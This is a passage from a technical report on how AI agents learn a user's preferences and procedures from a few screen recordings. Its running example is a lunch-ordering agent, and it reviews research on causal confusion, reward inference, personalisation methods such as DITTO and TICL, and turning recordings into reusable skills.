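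Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary. As evidence, they found that copying dropped to the normal level when the adult performed the useless action on an object that did not touch the one with the toy. The children also did not copy every detail. When an adult pointlessly turned a cage by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied the turning found an easier way to do it.

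*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) reports results that are hard to explain with this causal reading. Even with familiar objects that left little to misunderstand, 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once. Afterwards, the children who had copied the action rated it as sillier than the other children did. Those who copied the action seem to have known that it was useless and performed it anyway.

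Children may copy useless steps for social reasons. They may want to be like the adult or to please them, or they may take the demonstration as a norm, the way one is supposed to do it. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one adult got the reward efficiently and another added useless steps. Children copied the useless steps if the adult who had performed them stayed in the room, and omitted them if that adult left. The review concludes that causal beliefs and social motives both contribute, and that their relative influence depends on the situation. Studies conflict on whether children stop copying once they think the experiment is over. They kept copying in Lyons and colleagues' study but stopped in a later one.

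Another, more practical explanation, "copy all, refine later", is that learners benefit from copying everything at first and dropping the useless parts with experience. This does not depend on children being naive, and *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten et al., 2016) found the same copying in adults who did not know they were in an experiment.

Software is often like the opaque box to an agent. Suppose the user types a project number into the "note for the courier" field. The number doesn't affect the lunch, but the employer's accounts department may need it on the receipt. If a deliberate step takes little effort and the agent can't see its effects, it seems sensible to keep the step, and the agent can drop it if it later sees that the step does nothing. Hoehl and colleagues report that children do not copy useless actions that the adult marks as accidental, for instance by saying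 "Oops". Screen recordings contain similar marks, such as a tap on "back" or a deleted word, and an agent can use them to recognise slips even in a single recording.

### When more information makes a policy worse

A learner can copy the right action and still connect it to the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a human driver from camera images. If the dashboard is in the picture, the network can see an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's behaviour in every frame except the one where braking starts and the one after it ends. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never starts braking. A network that can't see the dashboard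 has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on the actual cause of braking, such as a pedestrian in the road.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the fault, because the light and the braking also occur together in held-out recordings of the human driver. They stop occurring together only when the network is in control. De Haan and colleagues point to earlier results from a realistic driving simulation, which compared a network given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

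The lunch recordings could contain a similar problem. Suppose the app puts an "Order again" badge on any restaurant the user has ordered from before. In the second recording, the user picks the restaurant that has the badge because of the first order. An agent that learns to follow the badge has mistaken an effect of the user's choice for its cause. Each order the agent places will preserve the badge, so the agent will keep choosing that restaurant even when it is no longer the nearest or the cheapest.

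De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. First, they train a single network to imitate the expert under every possible assumption about which features matter. In each training step, a random mask hides some of the features, and the network also receives the mask as an input, so it in effect learns a separate policy for each subset of features. All of these policies may fit the recordings, so the second stage chooses between them by *targeted intervention*, which means collecting new evidence about situations where they disagree. The learner can ask the expert what to do in those situations, or it can try out policies and compare the total score of each run. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each feature adds to the result instead of testing every combination.

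The researchers tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They deliberately added the learner's previous action to what it could see, which in the games meant showing a number in the corner of the screen. On the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the true causes. In two of the games, trial runs allowed the learner to perform as well as it did without the number, and they also helped in the third. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks but not in the games. The method depends on dividing the situation into separate features, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the features.

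Later methods avoid some of these demands. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses learners that repeat the previous action. Because this false cause is known in advance, the method needs no trial runs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) starts demonstrations from different situations and uses the differences to find features that the expert did not rely on. For the lunch agent, this could mean recording one order from a new account, which has no badges.

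Inferring a reward function does not avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes work that learned reward functions for three robot tasks from people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The learned functions relied on irrelevant features even with many comparisons.

### Masking irrelevant features

Recent work gets information from the demonstrator about what is relevant. *CIVIL* (2025) illustrates the need for this with a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration but fails as soon as somebody moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the demonstrator looks and trains the policy to attend to the same places. This would also help with the lunch orders, since a user who compares prices looks at them,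 but an ordinary screen recording does not capture gaze.

Words are easier to collect, and even a short instruction can narrow down what matters. In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each situation. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model (GPT-4o) marks each number as relevant or irrelevant, and these marks form a *mask*. For this instruction, only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop are relevant.

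The obvious way to use a mask is to delete everything irrelevant, but then a mistake by the language model removes information that the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues keep all the numbers and add a penalty during training:

total loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × the sum of |score with feature *j* altered − original score| over all irrelevant features *j*

To calculate the penalty, they add random noise to one irrelevant feature at a time and measure how much the reward function's score changes. A reward function is therefore penalised if it depends on the person's position when only the laptop matters. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. If the mask is wrong about a feature, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty.

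In simulation, this method generalised well from five demonstrations per preference. A comparison method given the same instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deleting the irrelevant features worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the user only says "Stay away", the language model (GPT-5 for this step) compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the table suggests that the user meant the table. This is the teleological stance again, since it involves finding a reason for not taking the efficient route. The model's suggestions included the correct reading 76.4% of the time. Of the features marked as relevant, 71% were, compared with 53% without this step and 79% with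 a clear instruction. But the share of relevant features that the masks included fell from 91% to 88%. The test covered only six preferences, each about a single object.

Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot. When the robot chose among recorded movements, the gap between its choices and the best one was 44.8% smaller than for the method without masks. Two experts gave all the demonstrations, acting out preferences they had been given, so the result shows that the method can handle imperfect movements. It is weaker evidence that the method works for users who have their own reasons and describe them badly. A mask also doesn't specify how much weight the user gives to each feature that matters. "Find me somewhere good nearby" would remove the badge from consideration, but an agent would still have to work out how much extra the user would pay for a shorter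 distance.

### Wrong models of how people err

Most of the causes in the table fit the noisily rational model badly, because they do not produce random mistakes. Suppose that answering a message during an order scores 1 point less than ignoring it if answering isn't part of the task, and 1 point more if it is. With β = 2.2, the model predicts that the user will answer about 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. If the user answers a message in both recordings, the evidence favours "answering messages is part of ordering lunch" by 81 to 1. An agent that accounts for interruptions, and expects one in half of all orders, gets a ratio of only about 3 to 1, which a common-sense prior easily outweighs.

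Such errors can do more damage than the human failings themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inferring with the correct model of a person's irrationality to always assuming noisy rationality. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a small reward because the large one is beyond that range. If we assume the person is noisily rational, this choice implies that the large reward can't be worth much more to them. Similarly, a user may pick an €8 meal with a €5 delivery fee over a €10 meal with free delivery because the fee appears only at checkout. An agent that assumes the user knew the full price will infer that the first meal is worth at least €3 more to them, when they only wanted to save money.

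An agent could try to learn the demonstrator's bias instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, and inferred the reward at the same time. This gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated exact planning, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Learning a planner also takes far more behaviour than a user's two recordings contain.

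How accurate the model of the user has to be is partly a mathematical question. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a demonstrator may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also constructs small biases that make the error arbitrarily large, but the researchers designed these biases to do as much harm as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Tests on control tasks with simulated and human data supported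 this.

The noisily rational formula shows how both outcomes can arise. If an agent assumes that β is 1.1 when it is really 2.2, its estimate of every difference in reward will be double the true value, but it will still rank the restaurants correctly and choose the right one. The mistake matters only when the agent compares the reward with something outside the formula, such as how much a question would annoy the user.

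Now suppose the user has a peanut allergy and would order a peanut dish by mistake once in 100,000 orders. A new menu puts that dish next to the user's usual one, and the mistake rate rises to one in 1,000. This changes fewer than one order in 1,000, but an agent that attributes the extra mistakes to a weaker aversion to peanuts will lower its estimate of that aversion by 40%, since ln 999 is about 6.9 and ln 99,999 is about 11.5. The rarer the mistakes were before the menu changed, the larger the error, with no upper limit. The agent will still prefer the peanut-free dish, all else being equal, but it may accept too high a risk of peanuts in return for faster delivery.

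## Learning a new user quickly from earlier data

A few demonstrations are enough only if the agent starts with a good prior, which can come from other users, a pretrained language model, or a long log of the same user's past actions. The prior misleads the agent when the user differs too much from the people whose data it was learned from, or when the user's own behavior has changed too much since the log was recorded.

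### Borrowing from other users

Suppose the lunch agent needs to know how much extra a new user would pay for a restaurant one kilometre nearer. Among earlier users this amount averages €2, with a standard deviation of €1. Each order in which the new user has to trade distance against price gives a rough estimate of that user's own amount, typically off by €2. A *hierarchical model* treats every user's amount as a draw from one shared distribution and combines the two kinds of evidence:

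estimate = group average + *k* × (user's own average − group average), where *k* = *n* / (*n* + 4)

Here *n* is the number of informative orders. The 4 is the variance of the error in a single order (2²) divided by the variance between users (1²). If two orders suggest that the new user would pay €5, *k* is 1/3 and the agent estimates €3. If 20 orders suggest the same, *k* is 5/6 and the estimate rises to €4.50.

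With these numbers, this pull towards the group average helps users within €2 of it and hurts the rest, about one user in 20. Estimates from two orders alone have a typical error of €1.41, and the pull cuts this to about €0.82 across all users. But for a user who really would pay €5, it increases the typical error to about €2.05, because the estimate is €2 too low on average. A test that reports only the average error over all users would show a clear improvement without showing that some users' estimates got worse.

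The two original recordings contain no informative orders, so from them the agent would estimate €2 for every new user, however unusual.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, applied this idea to whole reward functions. Their hierarchical method infers the unknown shared distribution together with each demonstrator's reward function. The demonstrations may come from one person doing several tasks or from several people who do the same task with different preferences. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, the method's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while a model that assumed a single reward function behind all the demonstrations slowly got worse. The simulations favoured the method because their rewards came from the kind of hierarchy it assumes.

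### Groups of users

If half of all users care only about distance and the other half only about price, their average preferences match no actual user. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) therefore groups unlabeled trajectories by intention. The algorithm starts with a random reward function for each group and then alternates between two steps. It calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group, then refits each group's reward function, weighting each trajectory by that probability. When a new trajectory arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to each group, and the agent acts on the average of the groups' reward functions, weighted by these probabilities.

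In one test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding collisions without trying to stay on the road, or hitting every car. The agent then had to continue in the style of a new recording. It did better with the grouped data than with the new recording alone or with all the styles pooled as if they came from one driver.

An agent that acts on a weighted average of different groups' goals may choose an option that none of the groups would. If "nearest" and "cheapest" are equally likely to be the user's goal, the agent would order from a restaurant that scores 0.8 under both rather than one that scores 1 under one and 0 under the other. This is the best choice if the agent can't ask the user.

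Users who fit no group are a bigger problem. Say a user picks a restaurant for its vegetarian menu, a choice with a probability of 2% under "nearest" and 0.1% under "cheapest". Starting from even odds, the agent becomes 95% sure that the user belongs to the "nearest" group, because the probabilities of the groups have to add up to one. It could notice the mistake by checking the probabilities of the choice before rescaling them, since a highest value of only 2% suggests that the list of groups is incomplete. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, a model in which the number of groups is not fixed. An unusual user can then form a new group, though two recordings provide little data for defining it.

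### Learned starting points

A reward function can also be a neural network that works directly on images, with far too many parameters to learn from five demonstrations. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. Their method looks for good starting values θ for the network's parameters. On each training task, it adjusts θ slightly to make a few demonstrations more probable:

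φ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on these demonstrations)

It then checks how well the adjusted values φ explain other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to reduce this second error. θ need not be a good reward function for anything. In simple models, taking a few adjustment steps from θ is equivalent to Bayesian estimation with a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. In deep networks the equivalence is only rough, but the number and size of the steps still control how close the estimate stays to what is typical, as *k* does in the lunch example, with fewer or smaller steps keeping it closer.

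In tests in simulated houses, an agent had to walk to an object or carry it to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, the method succeeded on 77.3% of new ones with five demonstrations each, compared with 65.4% when learning each task from scratch. Ordinary pretraining, which minimises the average error over all the earlier tasks before adapting to the new one, succeeded on 60.8%, so using the earlier data this way was worse than not using it. In a simpler game world, learning from scratch matched the method at about 20 demonstrations. The method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, which isn't true for a user with rare wishes.

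Similar work with language models needs data from many users, and such data are hard to get. *FSPO* (2025) describes a model that learns to infer a person's reward function from a few labelled preferences between answers. The model was trained on more than a million preferences that other language models had generated for invented users. Its personalised answers had a win rate of 87% with invented users and 70% with real ones, though the test with real users covered only open-ended questions. A model can evidently learn something about real users from invented ones, but the invented users still have to include the kind of people it will meet.

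### DITTO: the user's examples against the model's own text

A language model can write a competent email because its pretraining data included many of them, just as it can predict that milk goes in the fridge. But developers also train these models on the judgements of many people, which makes the models' emails polite and generic. If a user writes differently, the model's drafts for them will be pulled strongly towards the average, as with the €5 user.

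Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method called DITTO to overcome this pull with fewer than ten examples. The demonstrations here are finished texts, such as emails that the user wrote or corrected, with no record of how the user produced them. The method works as follows:

1. It briefly fine-tunes the model on the user's examples, which means adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output.
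2. The adjusted model writes several texts of its own for each prompt that the user answered.
3. DITTO assumes that the user's text is better than any of these. Seven examples with ten rival texts each therefore yield 70 comparisons without any further work by the user.
4. It updates the model so that the preferred texts become more probable and the others less so.
5. The updated model writes new texts, and the process repeats.

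DITTO also assumes that the model improves with each round, so it can rank all the texts, with the user's examples first, then the latest model's texts, then those of earlier versions. In training, 70% of the comparisons are between the user's examples and the current model's texts, 20% are between the user's examples and texts from earlier versions, and 10% are between texts from different versions of the model.

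The update uses *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises

−log σ(α × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))])

for each pair in which text A ranks above text B. π is the probability that the current model gives to a text, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula comes from a result about the best possible model for a given reward function:

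π(text) ∝ π_ref(text) × exp(reward of the text / α)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. DITTO is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning, although it has no separate, explicit reward function. Keeping the prior fixed was important. When the researchers let the reference model change along with the trained one, the win rate in one set of tests fell from 70.1% to 45.8%, probably because the model overfitted the few examples.

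The main tests used seven texts from each of 20 authors, ten students and ten journalists. DITTO ran on Mistral 7B, a small model, and GPT-4 judged which of two new texts sounded more like the author. In a separate study, 16 people judged emails written for them. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

| Method | Students' writing | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
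| DITTO (Mistral 7B) | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples only (Mistral 7B) | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Examples in the prompt (GPT-4) | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Examples in the prompt (Mistral 7B) | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| The user's own written prompt (GPT-4) | – | – | 46.9% |
| No examples (GPT-4) | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant on the students' writing. The user study is better evidence, because the participants judged texts meant for themselves and did not know which method had produced them. Each participant chose four email tasks, gave two examples for each of two tasks, and compared the methods on the other two. Many were doctoral students who knew how to prompt language models, and even they did slightly worse by describing what they wanted than by giving examples. However, the new tasks were also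 emails, so the study did not test whether the learned style carries over to other kinds of writing.

Three examples improved the win rate by 11.9% over a single example, and seven improved it by 15.4%, so most of that gain came by the third example. One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of the model's texts by preference, but training on all of them worked less well than using four demonstrations.

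DITTO's central assumption is that the user always prefers their own text to the model's. This is a weakness because it treats a typo or a hurried ending as something the user wanted, and it trains the model away from its own text even where the user would have liked it just as much. The method can detect incidental behaviour only if that behaviour varies between examples. It also worked better for authors whose examples resembled one another, with a moderate correlation of 0.42.

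### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) keeps DITTO's comparisons without changing the model's weights. Its method, TICL, starts with a prompt that contains the user's examples. The model attempts one of the tasks the user has done, compares its attempt with the user's text and explains the difference in style. TICL then adds the failed attempt and the explanation to the prompt and repeats the process with the next task.

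TICL won 76.6% of comparisons with DITTO on average, but this figure is misleading because TICL ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, while DITTO ran on the much smaller Mistral 7B. On the students' writing, Claude beat DITTO in 74.0% of comparisons with only the user's examples in its prompt, and TICL raised this to 79.5%. The increase was larger with GPT-4o, from 42.5% to 53.0%. Cho and colleagues also selected the writers whom their automatic judge could identify most reliably, so the results may not hold for people whose style varies.

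*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's weights using the user's ordinary replies instead of finished texts. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a sentence and complains. The method adds the complaint to the same model's input and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. Training then makes the words whose probability fell less likely. The user doesn't have to prepare demonstrations, but the tests of adaptation to individuals used only simulated users.

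### Predicting actions from activity logs

Almost every email shows a user's writing style, but the lunch agent needs to see particular choices, such as orders from days when the nearest restaurant was not the cheapest. The user's phone may contain dozens of earlier orders, including some of these. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) studied similar logs in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They collected a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use, and had a vision-language model describe what each person was doing. This produced about 360,000 actions of about 15 seconds each.

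The model LongNAP is given a user's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. It first writes a short guess about what the user is trying to do and uses it to search its earlier notes on that user. It then uses the notes it finds to revise the guess and make its prediction. Training needs no labels from the user, because the log records what happened next. Another language model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the user actually did, and LongNAP is trained on that score.

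The researchers first trained a separate model for each user on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. These models scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash with similar past episodes in its prompt. In a check by two of the researchers, LongNAP's predictions won 79% of comparisons with other methods. But only 17.1% of predictions scored 0.5 or more, the level at which the main actions roughly match, and only 26% of the most confident tenth did, so an agent that carried out such predictions unasked would usually do the wrong thing.

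A single LongNAP model trained on ten people predicted the actions of five held-out users 13% better than Gemini did. The improvement came from three of the five, and on the other two LongNAP only matched Gemini. For these same five people, models trained on their own data had beaten Gemini by almost half. LongNAP could also search notes on the held-out users' past activity, so it had more information about them than it would about someone who has recorded only two lunch orders. The result shows that skill at using logs transfers between people to some extent, but not how well the model would do with only a few recordings.

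Logs help when two recordings are too similar, but they make incidental behaviour harder to deal with. If the user always answers messages while ordering lunch, a model can score well by predicting the messages. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. Some people are also easy to predict because they mostly do one thing. One participant used the phone almost exclusively for online surveys, and even Gemini scored 0.42 on that log.

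### Changing the weights or adding to the prompt

Changing a model's weights for each user can overcome the model's default writing style, which mostly persists when the model only sees examples in the prompt. In the DITTO user study, GPT-4 kept using phrases such as "greatly appreciate" after seeing the participants' emails. On Mistral 7B, where both approaches used the same model, DITTO's average win rate was 33 points higher than that of examples in the prompt. The trained model also no longer needs the examples each time it writes, while TICL's long prompts take more computation to process.

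But DITTO took 15 minutes to train for one user, and each user needs a separate set of adjustments that has to be stored and loaded. Training on one person's emails can also damage other abilities. In a test with one author's examples, the model went from solving 31% of programming problems to 13%, and it sometimes replied that it had no idea how to write code. Shaikh and colleagues restored the 31% by using the original model to select, for each request, whether to switch on the user's adjustments. This works for programming, which has little to do with anyone's emails, but it would be harder for a request that needs both the user's style and a damaged ability.

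Prompts work with models whose weights are not available, but they need a capable model. When Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the models imitated the failed attempts included in the prompt as warnings. Prompts made for one model also work less well with another. GPT-4o won 31.0% of comparisons with the authors' real texts using its own TICL prompts, but only 18.3% using those made for Claude, fewer than with plain examples. A user who changes models may therefore have to repeat the process, much as they would with trained weights.

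Both studies applied DITTO only to Mistral 7B, so it isn't clear which approach would work better on a strong model. Claude's results with plain examples suggest that better models need less training to adopt a person's style. LongNAP's results suggest the opposite for habits that take weeks of data to learn. They also show that the two approaches complement each other. Removing the search through earlier notes from the models trained on individual users lowered the average score for a subset of five users from 0.38 to 0.32.

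Two recorded lunch orders are too little data to justify training separate weights for a user. A prompt also lets new information take effect at once. A user who becomes vegetarian can add a line to the prompt before the next order, whereas weights trained on a year of steak orders will keep favouring steak until someone retrains them.

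## Turning a recording into a reusable procedure

A prompt can hold a user's procedure (which site to open, what to check before paying, when to stop) as well as their preferences. Many recent systems that learn from recordings store the procedure as this kind of text, often as a skill. Turning a recording into text takes several stages, and a mistake at any stage can become an instruction in the text.

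Suppose the user now orders lunch for the team. They ask three colleagues in a chat what they want, add a dish for each, answer an email about a meeting, read the allergy notice and pay. The recording contains a few minutes of video and perhaps a hundred events such as "left click at 1900, 30", but the useful procedure might be ten lines long. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (August 2026) describes how to separate the tasks in a recording and work out their structure. *Work2Skill* (October 2026) adds a recorder, a way of writing skills and tests of how well the skills work.

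### Recording more than clicks

A click's coordinates show where the user clicked but not what they clicked on. The recorder in *Work2Skill* therefore puts the screen video, the mouse and keyboard events, and labels from the accessibility tree on one timeline. The accessibility tree is the description of windows, buttons and fields that applications provide for screen readers and similar aids. For example, one click in the collection appears as "Left Click push button - Calendar", 3.9 seconds into the video, with a screenshot from that moment.

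The labels aren't always reliable. By default, the Linux version copies the tree only every two seconds, so it can miss a menu that disappears as soon as the user chooses from it. If a click has no label, the software may use the label from the nearest suitable event within three seconds, which could belong to a different button. The recorder also waits for the screen to settle after an action before saving a still image, but if that takes too long, it may save a half-loaded page that doesn't show what the action achieved.

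ALLOY, the browser system by Li and colleagues, gets its labels from the web page's code and starts discarding incidental behaviour while the user is still working. It ignores clicks on page backgrounds, waits until the user has finished typing and records only the final text. If the user types one delivery address, deletes it and types another, the log should contain only the second. This removes some slips that a model might otherwise treat as steps, but it also removes evidence that the user hesitated.

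### Describing actions and grouping them

Task Model Induction, the method in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, first gives a vision-language model the recorded operation for each event, along with screenshots from before and after it. The model then generates a description of what the user did, to which document or page, and in which application. In one example, a click at (1900.8, 29.5) turned out to bring an app to the foreground.

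The prompt limits the model to describing the immediate operation. The model must rely mainly on the earlier screenshot, use the later one only to clarify what changed, and write "not sure" if the operation is unclear from the screen. Without this restriction, a model that had seen soup in the basket might describe every menu the user opened as part of a search for soup, even if the user was only browsing.

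Next, the method groups the events in two passes. The first runs backwards from the end of the recording and joins events that together change something. For example, clicking on the address field, typing and pressing Enter make up one action. This pass runs backwards because only later events can confirm that the new address is in place. The second pass runs forwards, because a person adopts an aim before acting on it, and joins the actions into activities that each have one local aim. Later stages never divide the recording again, so an activity that mixes two aims stays mixed. This kind of error affected about 6% of the goals in the finished models.

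### Separating the tasks

The method then sorts the activities by task. It goes through them in order and keeps a short profile of each task found so far, with a summary and identifiers such as file names, people and web addresses. Each activity joins the task whose profile fits it best, or starts a new task. The identifiers help because one task can appear under several names. In one recording, the same website appeared as a code folder called "study-frontend" and as the address "review-trial.web.app". A final pass merges tasks that have the same aim.

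The prompt assigns each message to the task it is about, so a message asking a colleague what they want for the team lunch would count as part of the order, and the email about the meeting would not.

To test the sorting, the researchers cut 38 recorded work sessions into two to four pieces each and shuffled the pieces into mixtures of 2 to 15 tasks. The method scored 0.974 on the adjusted Rand index, where a perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. Its estimate of the number of tasks was off by 0.48 on average. Within a mixture, 96.7% of task pairs shared an application, so sorting by application would not have been enough.

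Every piece contained at least ten activities, though, and answering one email takes far fewer. The original sessions did include some real distractions, which counted against the method. In a sample of its decisions, the most common error was to split off part of a task as a separate task, and in a third of these cases that part was personal activity unrelated to the assigned work. The benchmark counts this as an error because each session has only one label, but an agent learning to order lunch should set personal browsing aside.

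### Goals, steps and loops

For each task, Task Model Induction builds two trees independently and then combines them. The *goal tree* represents why the user acted. The aim of the whole task is at the root and the recorded activities are the leaves, with intermediate outcomes in between. Each entry describes an outcome without specifying how to reach it, for example "provision reviewer accounts" instead of "set up each account and verify its sign-in". These goals still apply when the user switches to an app with different buttons.

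The *control-flow tree* describes how the user organised the work in time. Böhm and Jacopini showed in 1966 that sequence, repetition and choice are enough to express any procedure. The tree contains sequences and two kinds of repetition, but no choices.

| Structure | Evidence needed in the recording | Example from the team lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Steps in a certain order | Fill the basket, then pay. |
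| For each | The same pattern at least twice, with different objects | Add a dish for each colleague. |
| While | Repeated attempts that stop when a condition holds | Reload the page until the restaurant opens. |
| Choice | Not visible | If the notice mentions peanuts, pick another dish. |

A recording contains only the path the user took. In the team lunch recording, the user reads the allergy notice, finds nothing alarming and pays. The video doesn't show what they would have done about a peanut warning, or even that they made a decision, since reading the notice looks like any other scrolling. This gap is serious because an agent needs the missing branches when circumstances differ from those in the recording. A second recording, from a day with a warning, would show one of these branches. Without such recordings, the agent has to get them from general knowledge or from the user.

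Loops have a milder form of the same problem. The method requires every "for each" loop to list its items, so the loop in the lunch order would list Anne, Ben and Carla. That list could mean everyone in the chat, everyone who replied or just these three people. The same ambiguity arises in Halbert's example, where a user deleted two files from a list of three.

The two trees often divide the work differently. In one example, the control-flow tree had a single loop for setting up accounts, while the goal tree had a separate goal for each account. The combined tree keeps the loop and puts the goals inside it. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 74.9% of the combined tree's step descriptions matched what had happened, compared with 63.2% for the control-flow tree alone and 56.0% when the model built both trees in one go.

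A workflow summary made with an earlier tool reached only 30.3%. The size of this lead depends on the judge, and with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the figures were 87.8% and 68.6%. The results also vary from run to run, and three repetitions of the whole process averaged 69.1% with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Descriptions were less accurate where users had corrected errors or searched around (66.7%) than in straightforward stretches (79.9%), and 89% of the sessions contained at least one correction.

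Task Model Induction keeps detours because every activity has to appear somewhere in the finished tree. A detour often gets its own goal there. Whoever writes the procedure afterwards has to decide whether the detour was incidental.

The researchers also tested whether the trees help a model write reusable skills. They took one successful demonstration from each of 20 families of related tasks. GPT-5-mini, a small model, turned each demonstration into a skill and then used it on held-out tasks from the same family. It got 18.6% of these tasks right with skills made from the trees, 14.3% with the better of two alternatives (the raw demonstration and a summary of it), and 8.6% without any skill.

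The paper reports a 30% relative improvement over the alternatives. The underlying percentages would fit 13 and 10 correct results out of 70, so the difference may be only three tasks. With skills written by human experts, only 10.0% of results were correct, although those skills covered far more of the benchmark's criteria. Evidently, a small model can't always use a thorough skill.

### Constants and parameters

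Some values in a recording are part of the procedure, while others apply only to the day it was recorded. In the team lunch, the office address is probably a constant and the dishes are *parameters*, which the user supplies each time. The company card could be either. Telling the two apart is Halbert's data description problem again, and current systems deal with it at different times.

ALLOY stores a workflow with all the values the user entered, and decides which of them to replace only when the user has a new task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user records their research on the iPhone 17 Pro and later asks for the same research on a Huawei phone. One call to a language model replaces the product name, web addresses and other specific values with placeholders, each with a description of what belongs there. A second call fills the placeholders to suit the new request. Waiting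 makes the decision easier because the user has just said what is different. In the researchers' study, all 12 participants adapted a workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

*Work2Skill* writes the skill before anyone knows the next task, so it has to settle in advance which details can change. Under its rules, authors replace names, dates and other inputs with parameters but keep formulas, thresholds, selection rules and any required order. One of its demonstrations shows how hard it is to separate the two cleanly. The task was to book the restaurant Cotogna for ten people, look at three other restaurants in the Scranton area in case Cotogna was full, save the top two as favourites and then confirm the booking.

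The resulting skill treats the restaurant, the date and the party size as inputs. It also lists the area for fallback restaurants as an input, but its steps still refer to "Scranton-area" restaurants. It is unclear from the recording whether the user lives in Scranton or was only there for a party. The fixed location is useful in the first case, but in the second it gives an agent conflicting instructions when it books a table in another city.

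### Writing the skill

The skill writer in *Work2Skill* is itself an agent. It reads the task instruction, then chooses which parts of the recording to look at, such as the list of actions, some still images or a few seconds of video. It writes a draft, goes back to the recording if something is unclear, and revises. For the restaurant task, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls, in which it looked at 22 images and two series of frames from a video of about two and a half minutes.

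Under the rules for authors, the writer should leave out retries and idle actions unless they teach the agent how to recover from an error. The restaurant skill, for example, includes a warning that the search page may go back to its default date and party size, along with what to do if that happens. If the person in the recording changed a setting that the task didn't call for, the writer should leave that out too. If the evidence leaves something unclear, the writer must either include a check that the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation.

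These rules work only because the writer always sees the task instruction, so it can compare every recorded step with what the person was supposed to do. The lunch agent from the beginning of this report has no such instruction for its recordings. Work2Skill is therefore mainly a method for learning how to do a task whose aim is already known. It would help the lunch agent navigate the app, but it wouldn't particularly help it work out whether the user wanted the nearest restaurant or the cheapest.

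Before the writer can finish, a program checks that the skill has a name, a description and some content, and that the writer has read the final version. It doesn't check whether the steps are correct, and nobody runs the skill at this stage, so a wrong step may go unnoticed until an agent follows it.

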